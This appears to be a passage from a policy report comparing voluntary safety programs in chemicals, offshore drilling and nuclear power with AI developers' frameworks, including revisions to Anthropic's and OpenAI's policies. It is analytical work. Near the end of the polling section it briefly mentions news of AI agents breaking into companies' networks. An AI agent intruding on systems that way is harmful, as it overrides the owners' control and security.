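AI safety frameworks are more specific than the Responsible Care codes because they tie named capabilities to particular safeguards. But an AI developer can amend its own framework, whereas a chemical company could not rewrite the codes alone because they belonged to the association.

The chemical association had expelled no members by 2000, whereas AI developers can now be fined under California's SB 53. But the association eventually went further than California on outside checks, since SB 53 requires no independent audit. The studies of certification suggest that supporters of AI audits should care what the auditor examines. An auditor who confirms that a developer has a risk committee, a testing schedule and a signed report is doing roughly what the chemical certifiers did. To learn whether the safeguards work, the auditor would have to test them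 on the model.

The difference between accidents and pollution may also help predict which promises AI developers will keep. Protecting a model's weights from theft is like preventing an explosion, because the company itself suffers if it fails. A long pause is more like cutting unregulated emissions, because the company bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to other people. A long pause is therefore the promise that most needs an outside enforcer.

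The largest gap is in public data. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because Congress had required all large plants, including those owned by non-members, to report their releases, starting before the program began. They wrote that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI is now one of those industries because developers choose which test results to publish.

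Better reporting would only partly solve this, because the harms that AI frameworks address are rare. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on 304 serious accidents, yet their two estimates differed by a factor of more than four. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and California now requires every large one to have a framework, so researchers will have few comparable companies without one. They would do better to measure something that happens often, such as how frequently a developer's safeguards fail when outsiders try to get past them.

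## Voluntary safety management in offshore drilling and private inspection in nuclear power

American offshore oil companies kept their safety program voluntary for almost two decades by persuading their regulator to wait and see whether a rule was needed. Nuclear power companies also set up a private program after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but theirs had inspectors and was backed by a federal agency that could close plants.

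### How a planned rule became a voluntary standard

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, regulated drilling in federal waters and collected the government's income from it. In 1989 it asked the Marine Board, a committee of the National Research Council, to study its inspections. The board found that companies could obey the rules without being safe. The council called this "a compliance mentality", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OCS lessees may be given more leeway* (1991). The agency's task force recommended requiring every operator to have an approved safety management program to find hazards, control changes, train workers and investigate accidents.

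The agency published the idea in July 1991. Many commenters urged it to wait and let the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, write a voluntary standard. Agency staff joined API's drafting committee, and API published Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75) in May 1993. The Minerals Management Service's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (1994) said that RP 75 "generally captures our perception" of what a program should contain. The agency postponed the rule for two years to see whether companies would adopt the standard.

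At the end of the two-year trial, the Minerals Management Service announced another year of monitoring in *MMS Needs More Data to Assess Safety and Environmental Management Program* (July 1996). Companies had made progress on their plans, but the agency had too little evidence that crews were using them offshore. In August 1997 it decided to keep the program voluntary as long as adoption remained satisfactory, according to its *Safety and Environmental Management Program (SEMP) on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (1997). It reserved the right to regulate later.

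Adoption of RP 75 later fell. Operators that reported having a program accounted for 98% of offshore production in 1998 but only about 60% in 2006. In 2009, 54% of operators had a program, and some of those left out parts of RP 75. These figures come from BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), a rule issued by the agency's successor. Companies had the most reason to adopt RP 75 while the agency was still deciding whether to regulate, so the decline fits the view that the threat of a rule had sustained adoption. But the surveys relied on what companies reported, and the mix of companies producing oil may also have changed.

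### The 2009 proposal and BP's letter

In May 2006, the Minerals Management Service's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur in the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (2006) reopened the question by inviting comments on voluntary and mandatory approaches. Only eight people or organizations replied, and four of them wanted the agency to require everything in RP 75. In June 2009, the agency proposed a narrower rule covering hazard analysis, control of changes, operating procedures and equipment condition. It had reviewed 33 investigations of major accidents, in which 14 people died, and linked most of the accidents to failures in these areas.

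BP opposed the proposal. Morrison (2009), who ran the company's production in the Gulf of Mexico, wrote to the agency on September 14 that the industry's statistics showed voluntary programs based on RP 75 "have been and continue to be very successful". He said BP already had a management system with every element of the proposed rule but did not support "extensive, prescriptive regulations".

Morrison's detailed requests were mostly about who would check the programs. BP's own senior staff audited its facilities every three or four years, and he thought those audits should be enough. He asked the agency to drop a requirement that companies report on each audit within 30 days and offered to let inspectors see the results on request. He also wanted to remove a section on choosing contractors because he thought existing training rules already covered it.

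A day later, the Offshore Operators Committee and American Petroleum Institute (2009) made the same case in a joint letter. They saw "no compelling reason" for a mandate and warned that companies would have to rewrite programs that worked. They argued that compulsory programs often become paperwork exercises, a fair concern given the Marine Board's findings on compliance. They also pointed out that 14 of the agency's 33 accidents involved loss of well control, in which oil or gas escapes from a well. They doubted that a mandate would do much for well control, which they called "already a vital and highly scrutinized activity".

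Neither letter rejected regulation completely, since both offered a short rule that would make RP 75 compulsory by reference. Morrison also suggested that companies could certify their own compliance if the agency insisted on writing a new rule. API's other two options were to suspend the rulemaking and either keep the voluntary program or hold more discussions.

### The Deepwater Horizon and the mandatory rule

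On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 men. A week later, API denied a press report that the industry had tried to stop the proposed safety rule. Van Ryan (2010), in *Straight Talk about Safety Rules*, wrote that API supported effective safety management but had found the proposal confusing and rigid. However, her summary of API's letter includes its request to suspend the rulemaking, which weakens the denial.

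The 2009 proposal came too late to prevent the blowout. The agency had finished collecting comments only seven months earlier, and companies would have had a year to comply once the rule took effect. BP also said it had every element the rule would have required. A rule in the 1990s would have given inspectors more than a decade to learn whether such programs worked on the rigs, but nobody can know whether they would have caught the mistakes at Macondo.

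The accident discredited the evidence that the industry had used against the rule. In its letter, API cited a fall of more than 80% in the rate of recorded injuries between 1996 and 2008. Such figures mostly measure falls, sprains and other common accidents. They are a poor guide to the chance of a blowout, which depends on how well a company designs, tests and maintains its wells. Massey Energy had likewise cited its injury rate to investors before 29 of its miners died.

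An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and federal investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety instead of controlling major hazards. BP's Sustainability Review for 2009 still highlighted a 75% reduction in injury rates and spills since 1999. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of President Obama's Oil Spill Commission, BP's offshore safety record in the Gulf had reportedly been excellent until the blowout.

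AI developers face a similar problem in choosing what to measure. Models flatter users and give harmful answers often enough for developers to track the rates. Lower rates are useful to customers, but they are weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

In October 2010 the government made all of RP 75 compulsory. The agency that replaced the Minerals Management Service issued the rule, required operators to submit audit reports, and could fine them or bar them from operating offshore. The agency adopted the industry's text, as API had offered, but added the checks that BP had wanted to limit. At first a company could use its own qualified staff as auditors. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar, Bromwich Announce Proposed Rule to Further Strengthen Workplace Safety* (2011) announced plans for a stricter version, and since June 2015 an accredited outside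 auditor has had to lead each audit.

RP 75 was still a flawed standard after it became compulsory. The Chemical Safety Board (2016), a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, later described API's approach to offshore safety management as outdated. But compulsory audits did give the regulator information it had lacked when the program was voluntary. *Latest SEMs News*, from BSEE, the bureau that now enforces the rule, includes an analysis of the fourth round of audits.

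### Whether a lobbying group can set safety standards

API had lobbied against the rule while writing the standard that the industry offered in its place. The presidential commission concluded that this damaged API's reliability as a standard setter. It acknowledged API's technical expertise but found its position "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist and public policy advocate". The commission wrote that API regularly resisted safety rules that would raise costs and had opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks.

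The effects went beyond API's members because the Interior Department had long adopted API standards as federal regulations. One industry representative told the commission that the standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. At the time of the blowout, federal rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and they did not cover the negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well is sealed.

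The commission based its finding largely on what industry officials told it, and lobbying may not have been the only cause of weak standards. API sets standards by consensus, so a company with poor practices can hold back a standard even if nobody is thinking about legislation. Moving standard setting out of a lobbying group would remove the pressure from lobbying but not the pressure from consensus.

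The commission recommended that the industry create a safety institute, with strong auditing, outside API. It argued that the public would not believe the industry had changed if an advocacy organization controlled the institute. In Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, Erik Milito, an API director, says that the report did "a great disservice" to the industry's workers. API was already developing its own safety program for deepwater drilling. *Compromised API Set for Key Safety Role*, by Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, called the plan "back to business as usual".

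API went ahead and founded the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization in 2011, but based it in Houston rather than Washington. API had written RP 75, already ran certification programs and had access to the industry's engineers, so it could start faster than a new body. It could also keep the center's staff apart from its lobbyists.

The conflict remains even with separate offices. If the center found that many operators were neglecting their safety programs, it would give legislators a strong argument for the regulation that API opposed. Its staff might still investigate honestly, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had.

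### The nuclear industry's private inspectors

The commission's model for an independent safety institute was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded INPO, following an earlier presidential commission's advice to set and police their own standards. Most of INPO's directors are chief executives of the companies it inspects, but a separate organization, now called the Nuclear Energy Institute, lobbies for the industry.

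Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known study of INPO. The title refers to the nuclear companies' position after Three Mile Island, when an accident at one badly run plant could have ended the business for all of them. Before Three Mile Island, according to Rees, each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The presidential oil commission quoted him to answer those who thought oil companies were too divided to form a similar institute.

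In 2010 the commission found that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people prepared for two weeks, spent two more on site, and then wrote up its findings. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from nuclear companies. Experts who joined for a single inspection could not come from the company under review. INPO paid salaries comparable with the industry's, which government agencies often cannot afford, so it could hire people as knowledgeable as those they inspected.

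INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. A 5 would have triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. It revealed the grades once a year to the 26 chief executives in a closed meeting, where the head of any company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Outside the meeting, it told only the site managers their results and let the industry's insurer look at the ratings. At a larger dinner, it congratulated the plants that had received a 1.

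Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners jointly own, charged lower premiums to sites with top INPO ratings. No company had left INPO. One that did would have had to show that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its coverage.

INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety agency. The two met four times a year, and INPO told the agency when it found serious problems at a plant. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported widespread failures at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some workers slept on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and wrote to the company repeatedly, but was not satisfied with the response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a plan for restarting it, an industry panel that INPO convened condemned the plan, and several top executives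 lost their jobs in 1988.

Peach Bottom made INPO's reputation, but it also shows the limits of peer pressure, since Philadelphia Electric resisted its peers until the government closed the plant. Still, INPO had experienced managers from rival companies tell the owners that the plant's leadership was at fault, which the NRC could not easily have done. Philadelphia Electric could hardly dismiss these managers as officials who did not understand the business.

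### What confidential ratings cost

Secrecy has a practical justification. Plant staff may speak more freely to inspectors who will not publish what they hear, and companies are more likely to lend good people to a program that will not embarrass them. INPO shared lessons with the whole industry without naming the plant. A company could not advertise a good grade without breaching confidentiality, so INPO's ratings were much less useful for safety branding than membership in Responsible Care, which chemical companies advertised.

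People living near a plant cannot learn that INPO has rated it a 4. The energy project of Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the NRC to obtain INPO reports that the agency held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them secret because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally release them to the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists said that INPO and the NRC had not inspected some plants rigorously enough, and asked whether an organization paid by the industry could be impartial.

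Outsiders cannot fully judge whether INPO made nuclear plants safer while its reports remain secret. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the three decades after its founding, which is encouraging. But every American plant belonged to INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison, and the NRC's changes to its own oversight after Three Mile Island may also have contributed. The Oil Spill Commission wrote only that INPO "does appear to have helped".

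Electric companies' handling of coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power stations, is a rough comparison. After opponents blocked federal and state regulation of the ash, the companies relied on their trade group's voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency reduced its role. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Tennessee Valley Authority owned the dam and also ran nuclear plants under INPO's inspections. One disaster is not enough to judge INPO's effect, and coal ash is less dangerous than a reactor. But the Authority worked under a strict private program in one business and a weak one in the other, so the companies' general attitude to safety is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two businesses.

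### AI developers as authors, graders and lobbyists

API wrote standards and lobbied, but it left compliance checks to individual companies. An AI developer's own staff write its framework, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and tell legislators what the framework shows about the need for a law. When outside reviewers take part, the developer usually chooses them and decides what they see. Critics of INPO objected to its dependence on industry money, but no single company controlled its inspectors.

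The closest AI counterpart to an industry institute is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to support safety research and develop best practices. Its members do most of their own lobbying, which avoids part of API's conflict. But its founders gave it no inspectors and no system for grading developers. In that respect it is more like the committee that wrote RP 75 than like INPO.

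California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, much as the government eventually required oil companies to follow RP 75. Both requirements depend on the quality of documents that the industry wrote. Under SB 53, however, each company writes its own framework, so a careless developer can adopt a weak one for itself but cannot veto its rivals' better policies.

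AI has some of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are few frontier developers, and Anthropic has told investors that an accident at any of them could damage them all. The comparison is weaker on trade secrets. When the electric companies founded INPO, most had their own territories and did not compete for customers, so letting another company's engineer inspect a plant carried little competitive risk. AI developers compete directly for customers and staff, and an inspector on loan from a rival might learn how to build a better model. The official who took charge of offshore regulation after the blowout raised the same concern about oil companies. Permanent inspectors with no job at a competitor would reduce the problem, but their expertise would be somewhat less current.

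Insurance could provide some of the pressure. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes a specialized insurer, ideally owned by its customers, to cover a few major AI developers against catastrophic losses. The insurer would have reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Trout warns of an "AI Three Mile Island" that would damage the whole industry's reputation, but he does not expect developers to set up such an insurer unless the government requires coverage. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says his employer did not fund the research.

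An AI inspectorate would also need a regulator to which it could refer a case like Peach Bottom. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but only up to $1 million per violation. No American agency has authority over AI models comparable to the NRC's power to close a reactor.

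## Whether voluntary programs weaken support for regulation

Philip Morris judged its youth smoking programs partly by whether legislators passed fewer restrictions, and BP praised voluntary safety management when it opposed a mandatory rule. Both companies assumed a voluntary program could reduce demand for a law, but they may have been wrong. Congress might have passed the same cigarette labeling law in 1965 even if the industry had never written an advertising code. Economists have worked out when voluntary programs should forestall regulation, and researchers at Stanford have tested part of the theory in experiments.

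### Doing just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, adapted a theory of how established companies keep competitors out of a market by making entry unprofitable. In their version, the possible entrants are citizens who might enter politics to demand a law. Campaigning takes time and money, so companies can deter them by voluntarily removing enough of the harm that a campaign against the rest isn't worthwhile.

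As a made-up illustration, suppose a law would cut pollution by 10 units, each worth 2 to citizens, and campaigning for it would cost them 12. They would gain 20 from the law, or 8 after the cost of the campaign, so they campaign. If companies instead cut 4 units voluntarily first, the law would add only 6 more, worth 12. That only equals the cost of campaigning, so nobody campaigns.

More generally, if a law would cut harm by *L* units worth *v* each, and a campaign costs *K*, companies can prevent the campaign by cutting *L* − *K*/*v* units. In this example, that is 10 − 12/2 = 4 units.

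An honest program of this size leaves citizens no worse off. They get 4 units worth 8 without campaigning, the same net benefit they would have had after paying to campaign for the law. If each unit costs the companies 1, they spend 4 instead of 10. Self-regulation can benefit society by saving the costs of a political fight, as *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* acknowledges, but the benefit may be smaller than a law's and depends on companies making a genuine effort.

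If citizens believe that companies have cut 4 units when the true figure is 1, the citizens still don't campaign. They end up with a benefit of 2 instead of the net 8 that a law would have brought. The companies spend 1 instead of 4, so they gain more by exaggerating than by keeping their word.

Nobody has a unit for the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon comparable to those regulators use for pollution, so citizens have to rely heavily on what AI developers disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments they made to the Biden administration. The average score on public reporting was 64%. Nearly all the companies had described inappropriate uses of their models, but only five got credit for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the others may have run evaluations without publishing them,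 but a citizen deciding whether to campaign for a law could not tell whether they had.

Citizens can protect themselves by discounting companies' claims. If they expect companies to deliver only half of any announced cut, they count an announcement of 4 units as 2. A law then seems to offer another 16 units, and the campaign goes ahead. An honest company would have to cut 8 units to get credit for 4, so it has a selfish reason to want third-party verification.

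Companies can also prevent a law by making campaigns more expensive. If campaigning costs 16, a cut of 2 units is enough to stop it, and if it costs 20, companies don't need to cut anything. Leading the Future, the political network that OpenAI's president helped launch, probably raises the cost of winning state AI laws. Anthropic's $20 million donation to a group that supports AI safeguards lowers it.

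A company that can't prevent a law may still gain from delaying it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a dispute between a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. When the regulator is active, the company regulates itself to preempt public rules, while activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. According to the paper's published summary, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Delay matters more in AI than in most industries because new models can make existing safeguards inadequate within months.

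### Evidence from toxic releases and survey experiments

The theory is that the threat of a law makes companies act, and that their actions then weaken the demand for a law. Maxwell and colleagues tested the first part, using rising membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat. They found that a greater threat led companies to reduce their releases of toxic chemicals.

This fits the model, since people who already belong to a group should be easier to organize. But conservationists also complain to local plants and buy from cleaner companies, so companies may have been responding to that pressure as well as to the prospect of a law. A fall in releases also doesn't show that anyone then gave up on legislation.

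Evidence from offshore drilling gives some support to the same part of the theory. Oil companies' reported use of their voluntary safety standard fell after the regulator stopped actively considering a rule. If AI developers respond the same way, a federal ban on state AI laws could weaken their frameworks even if the ban did not mention frameworks, because developers would have less reason to keep them strict.

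Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programs weaken support for regulation. Their research covered six environmental issues and included experiments with three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists. Relatively modest voluntary programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation.

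The result for activists and officials is the most striking. Voters might accept a company's assurances because they pay little attention to the subject, but activists and officials have more reason to look closely at what a program leaves undone.

Voluntary programs weakened support for regulation most when every company in the industry joined. One developer's framework should therefore weaken support for an AI law less than a joint pledge, such as the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 or the accord six of them signed in September 2026. This may help explain why OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 cited the White House commitments but not the company's own Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI has not given its reasons.

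In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra explained that companies may go beyond what the law requires to signal that they are solving a problem themselves, so that stricter rules seem unnecessary. He suggested that stock market circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp price falls, might prevent a tax.

In the economic model, citizens work out how much harm remains, whereas in Malhotra's explanation they respond to a signal that companies have the problem under control. If Malhotra's explanation is right, a persuasive AI safety framework could weaken support for a law even if it did little to reduce the danger.

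The experiments are a limited guide to AI politics. They dealt with environmental harms, which companies can often reduce step by step. A voter might accept a 40% cut in plastic waste as most of what they wanted, but might not be as satisfied with a partial reduction in the risk of a catastrophe. Real disputes also involve opponents who attack the voluntary program, as campaigners did with the chemical industry's Responsible Care. People who hear both sides may change their minds less than people who have only read about the program.

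### When voluntary practice leads to law

Voluntary action can also increase demand for a law. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied a voluntary federal program for cutting toxic pollution, noted that companies' reductions might deter environmental groups from lobbying, but might also spur tighter standards that "raise rivals' costs". A company that already meets a standard loses little when the government makes it compulsory, while its competitors have to pay to catch up, so the company may side with the people who want the law.

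A voluntary program can also show legislators that a rule is workable. In the illustration above, suppose the companies' 4-unit cut disproves the claim that plants can't run more cleanly, which lowers the campaign's cost from 12 to 10. A law would still add 12 in benefits, so citizens campaign. They end up with 10 after costs, 2 more than if companies had done nothing. The same program can therefore forestall a law or help pass one, depending on whether the law's remaining benefit to citizens would exceed the campaign's reduced cost.

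California provides the clearest example from AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a framework before legislators took up SB 1047, so legislators did not have to invent one or guess whether a company could produce one. SB 53 later required large developers to do roughly what the leading ones already did.

The 2010 offshore drilling rule also came from a voluntary standard, but the oil industry had published that standard 17 years earlier. The standard had given officials a reason to wait before regulating, though it also let them adopt a rule quickly after the Deepwater Horizon accident.

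Neither case shows what would have happened without the voluntary program. California might have passed a disclosure law anyway, or a stricter one. Both effects could also occur together. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programs reduced demand for much stricter rules, which is different from demand for a law that copies the program. A safety framework could therefore make it easier to pass a law requiring safety frameworks and harder to pass one that adds audits or liability.

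California legislators removed SB 53's audit requirement before passing the bill, which fits this pattern. But Illinois has since required outside audits, despite the voluntary frameworks and California's weaker law.

### Opinion on AI companies' commitments

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' safety commitments change people's support for regulating AI. The closest is a survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether they worked nationally or internationally.

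Respondents cared most about a proposal's goal, and were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Their preference for government regulation over self-regulation by companies was about a quarter as large, roughly three points, and varied by country. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred government regulation, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

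These results suggest that many people are open to self-regulation in principle if it aims at safety, so a company might lower the demand for a law by convincing them that its framework does. If trust in companies reduced the demand for rules, one would expect people who trusted technology companies to be less likely to agree that AI needs regulation, but they were not significantly so. That question was very general, however, and someone could agree that AI needs regulation while still thinking that the companies' current promises are enough for now.

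Respondents with a high level of education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred government authority more strongly than others did. Such people are probably more likely than average to organize campaigns or work for legislators, so company pledges may have less influence on the people who matter most in getting a law passed.

Recent American polls suggest that the companies have not persuaded most people. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* reports that 73% of the 1,277 adults in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and stronger oversight, so ignorance of the companies' position cannot explain most of the distrust. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that people tended to doubt companies would manage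 AI responsibly on their own, and linked this doubt to wider calls for government restrictions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, though such standards need not be laws.

Another Reuters/Ipsos poll began the day after the companies signed the White House accord, judging by the dates in Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Among registered voters, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation. The accord evidently did not eliminate demand for a law, but the poll cannot show whether it reduced that demand. Many voters may not have heard of the accord, and news of AI agents breaking into companies' networks was pushing opinion toward regulation.

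Answering a poll is also free, whereas in the economic model citizens get a law only if they are willing to pay for a campaign. Congress has passed no law setting limits on AI despite majority support in both parties. A pledge may therefore have less effect on how many people favor a law than on how hard they press for it and whether reluctant legislators can cite the pledge as a reason not to act.

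Researchers could test much of this by adapting Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. They could tell one group of respondents about a single developer's framework, a second about a joint pledge, a third about the same pledge with an outside auditor, and a fourth nothing. They could then ask everyone whether they support a law that only makes the pledge compulsory, whether they support a stricter law, and whether they would donate or write to a legislator in support of either. If the pledge raised support for the law that copied it and lowered support for the stricter one, the views Christiano and Campos expressed in 2023 would both be partly right.

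## What happened when developers changed commitments they had advertised

Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened parts of their safety frameworks after citing them to outsiders, and in 2026 both also accepted expensive delays for safety. These decisions are some of the best evidence of how reliable their promises were.

### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It finished some tests three days late, replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending the policy, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

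Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, but in three of the four cases its remedy included changing or clarifying the rule. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that a short deadline led to rushed and worse tests.

The new version also made it easier for Anthropic to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. Version 1.0 had allowed this only in an extreme emergency. According to GovAI, version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

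SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the company rewrote its safety policy. It objected mainly that Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds with looser descriptions. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, had criticized the policy in 2023, so the lower score was not surprising, but SaferAI applied the same published criteria to every company.

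Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. On May 14 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of a model's weights. The policy had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the standard, and version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

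Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The timing suggests that the company lowered the bar to fit the launch. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, gives another explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorized access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be true, since an approaching launch forces a company to decide what an ambiguous rule requires.

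The change did not affect Anthropic's grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which was a C+ in both July and December 2025. The index covers much more than one security standard, so a revised footnote was unlikely to change the grade.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of December 2023 made no exception for what competitors did. In April 2025, the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

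OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and other means. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. He pointed out that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use) and had omitted this from its list of changes.

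The clause resembled one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. It is reasonable because one company's restraint does little good if a rival is already selling a system with the same risks, but it lets the least careful competitor influence everyone else's standards. The promise to announce any adjustment is the most useful safeguard, since outsiders can see whether OpenAI keeps it. It is much harder for them to check OpenAI's judgment that overall risk has not increased.

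### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that language. The company said that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

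The table compares the main provisions, drawing on GovAI's analysis and Anthropic's texts.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | No such promise |
| Rivals' conduct | Strong safeguards by default, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did less | A lower default, which Anthropic would raise if rivals did more or if it had a clear lead |
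| Protecting weights from state-backed hackers | Required at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower being a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | One threshold, close to the higher of the old two |
| Plans for future safeguards | Required safety levels for more capable models | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but nonbinding goals |
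| Public account of risk | System cards and reports on particular safeguards | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards that it could adopt at similar cost. The change therefore mainly weakened its promises about later safeguards, which would be more expensive. It gave Anthropic little immediate relief from its current duties, but it removed the part of the policy closest to a costly signal.

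Four updates had followed by July. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do without a policy. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Under Anthropic's latest definition, in version 3.4 of its safety framework, a model reaches the automated research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major cause. Under version 2.2, a model that could replace one junior remote researcher would have reached the lower threshold. Anthropic would then have had to develop an argument that it had identified and reduced the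 main risks of a model pursuing its own goals.

### Reactions and measurable effects

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, described the old policy as a promise that if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". Semafor wrote in its headline on the new version that Anthropic had eased its safety restrictions to avoid slowing development.

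Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's revised commitments, then came to view them more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and thought it better for the company to admit a constraint than to retain a promise it would not honor. They also valued the new Risk Reports. But they worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and noted that Anthropic still set its own goals and judged its own progress.

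These are opinions about a text, and there is much less evidence that the change affected Anthropic's business. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after version 3.0. Fast-growing demand could have hidden the loss of some disappointed customers, but the loss cannot have been large. No one has published a survey comparing customers' or staff's trust in the company before and after the change. The clearest harm was to trust among people who follow AI safety closely, who are a small part of the market.

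Anthropic openly withdrew its most demanding promise without any visible commercial penalty, which is some evidence that the promise was a weaker costly signal than its publicity suggested. A secret breach, if discovered, might have cost the company more, because people could have punished it for lying as well as for changing its mind.

Later criticism has been broader. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, reports that the Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic in November 2026 for racing toward AI that can improve itself. It also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had just activated part of the RSP. If so, the company announced this around the time its shares were listed, when investors were paying close attention.

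### Karnofsky's defense

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defended it at length on the day of its release. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He says they never depended on unbreakable promises, because the embarrassment of missing its own standard would be enough to make a company work hard on a safeguard. Getting one company to stop while others continued was, he says, "not a core goal".

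The documents support him on the narrow point. Anthropic could amend the RSP from the start, and METR's template allowed an exception for competition.

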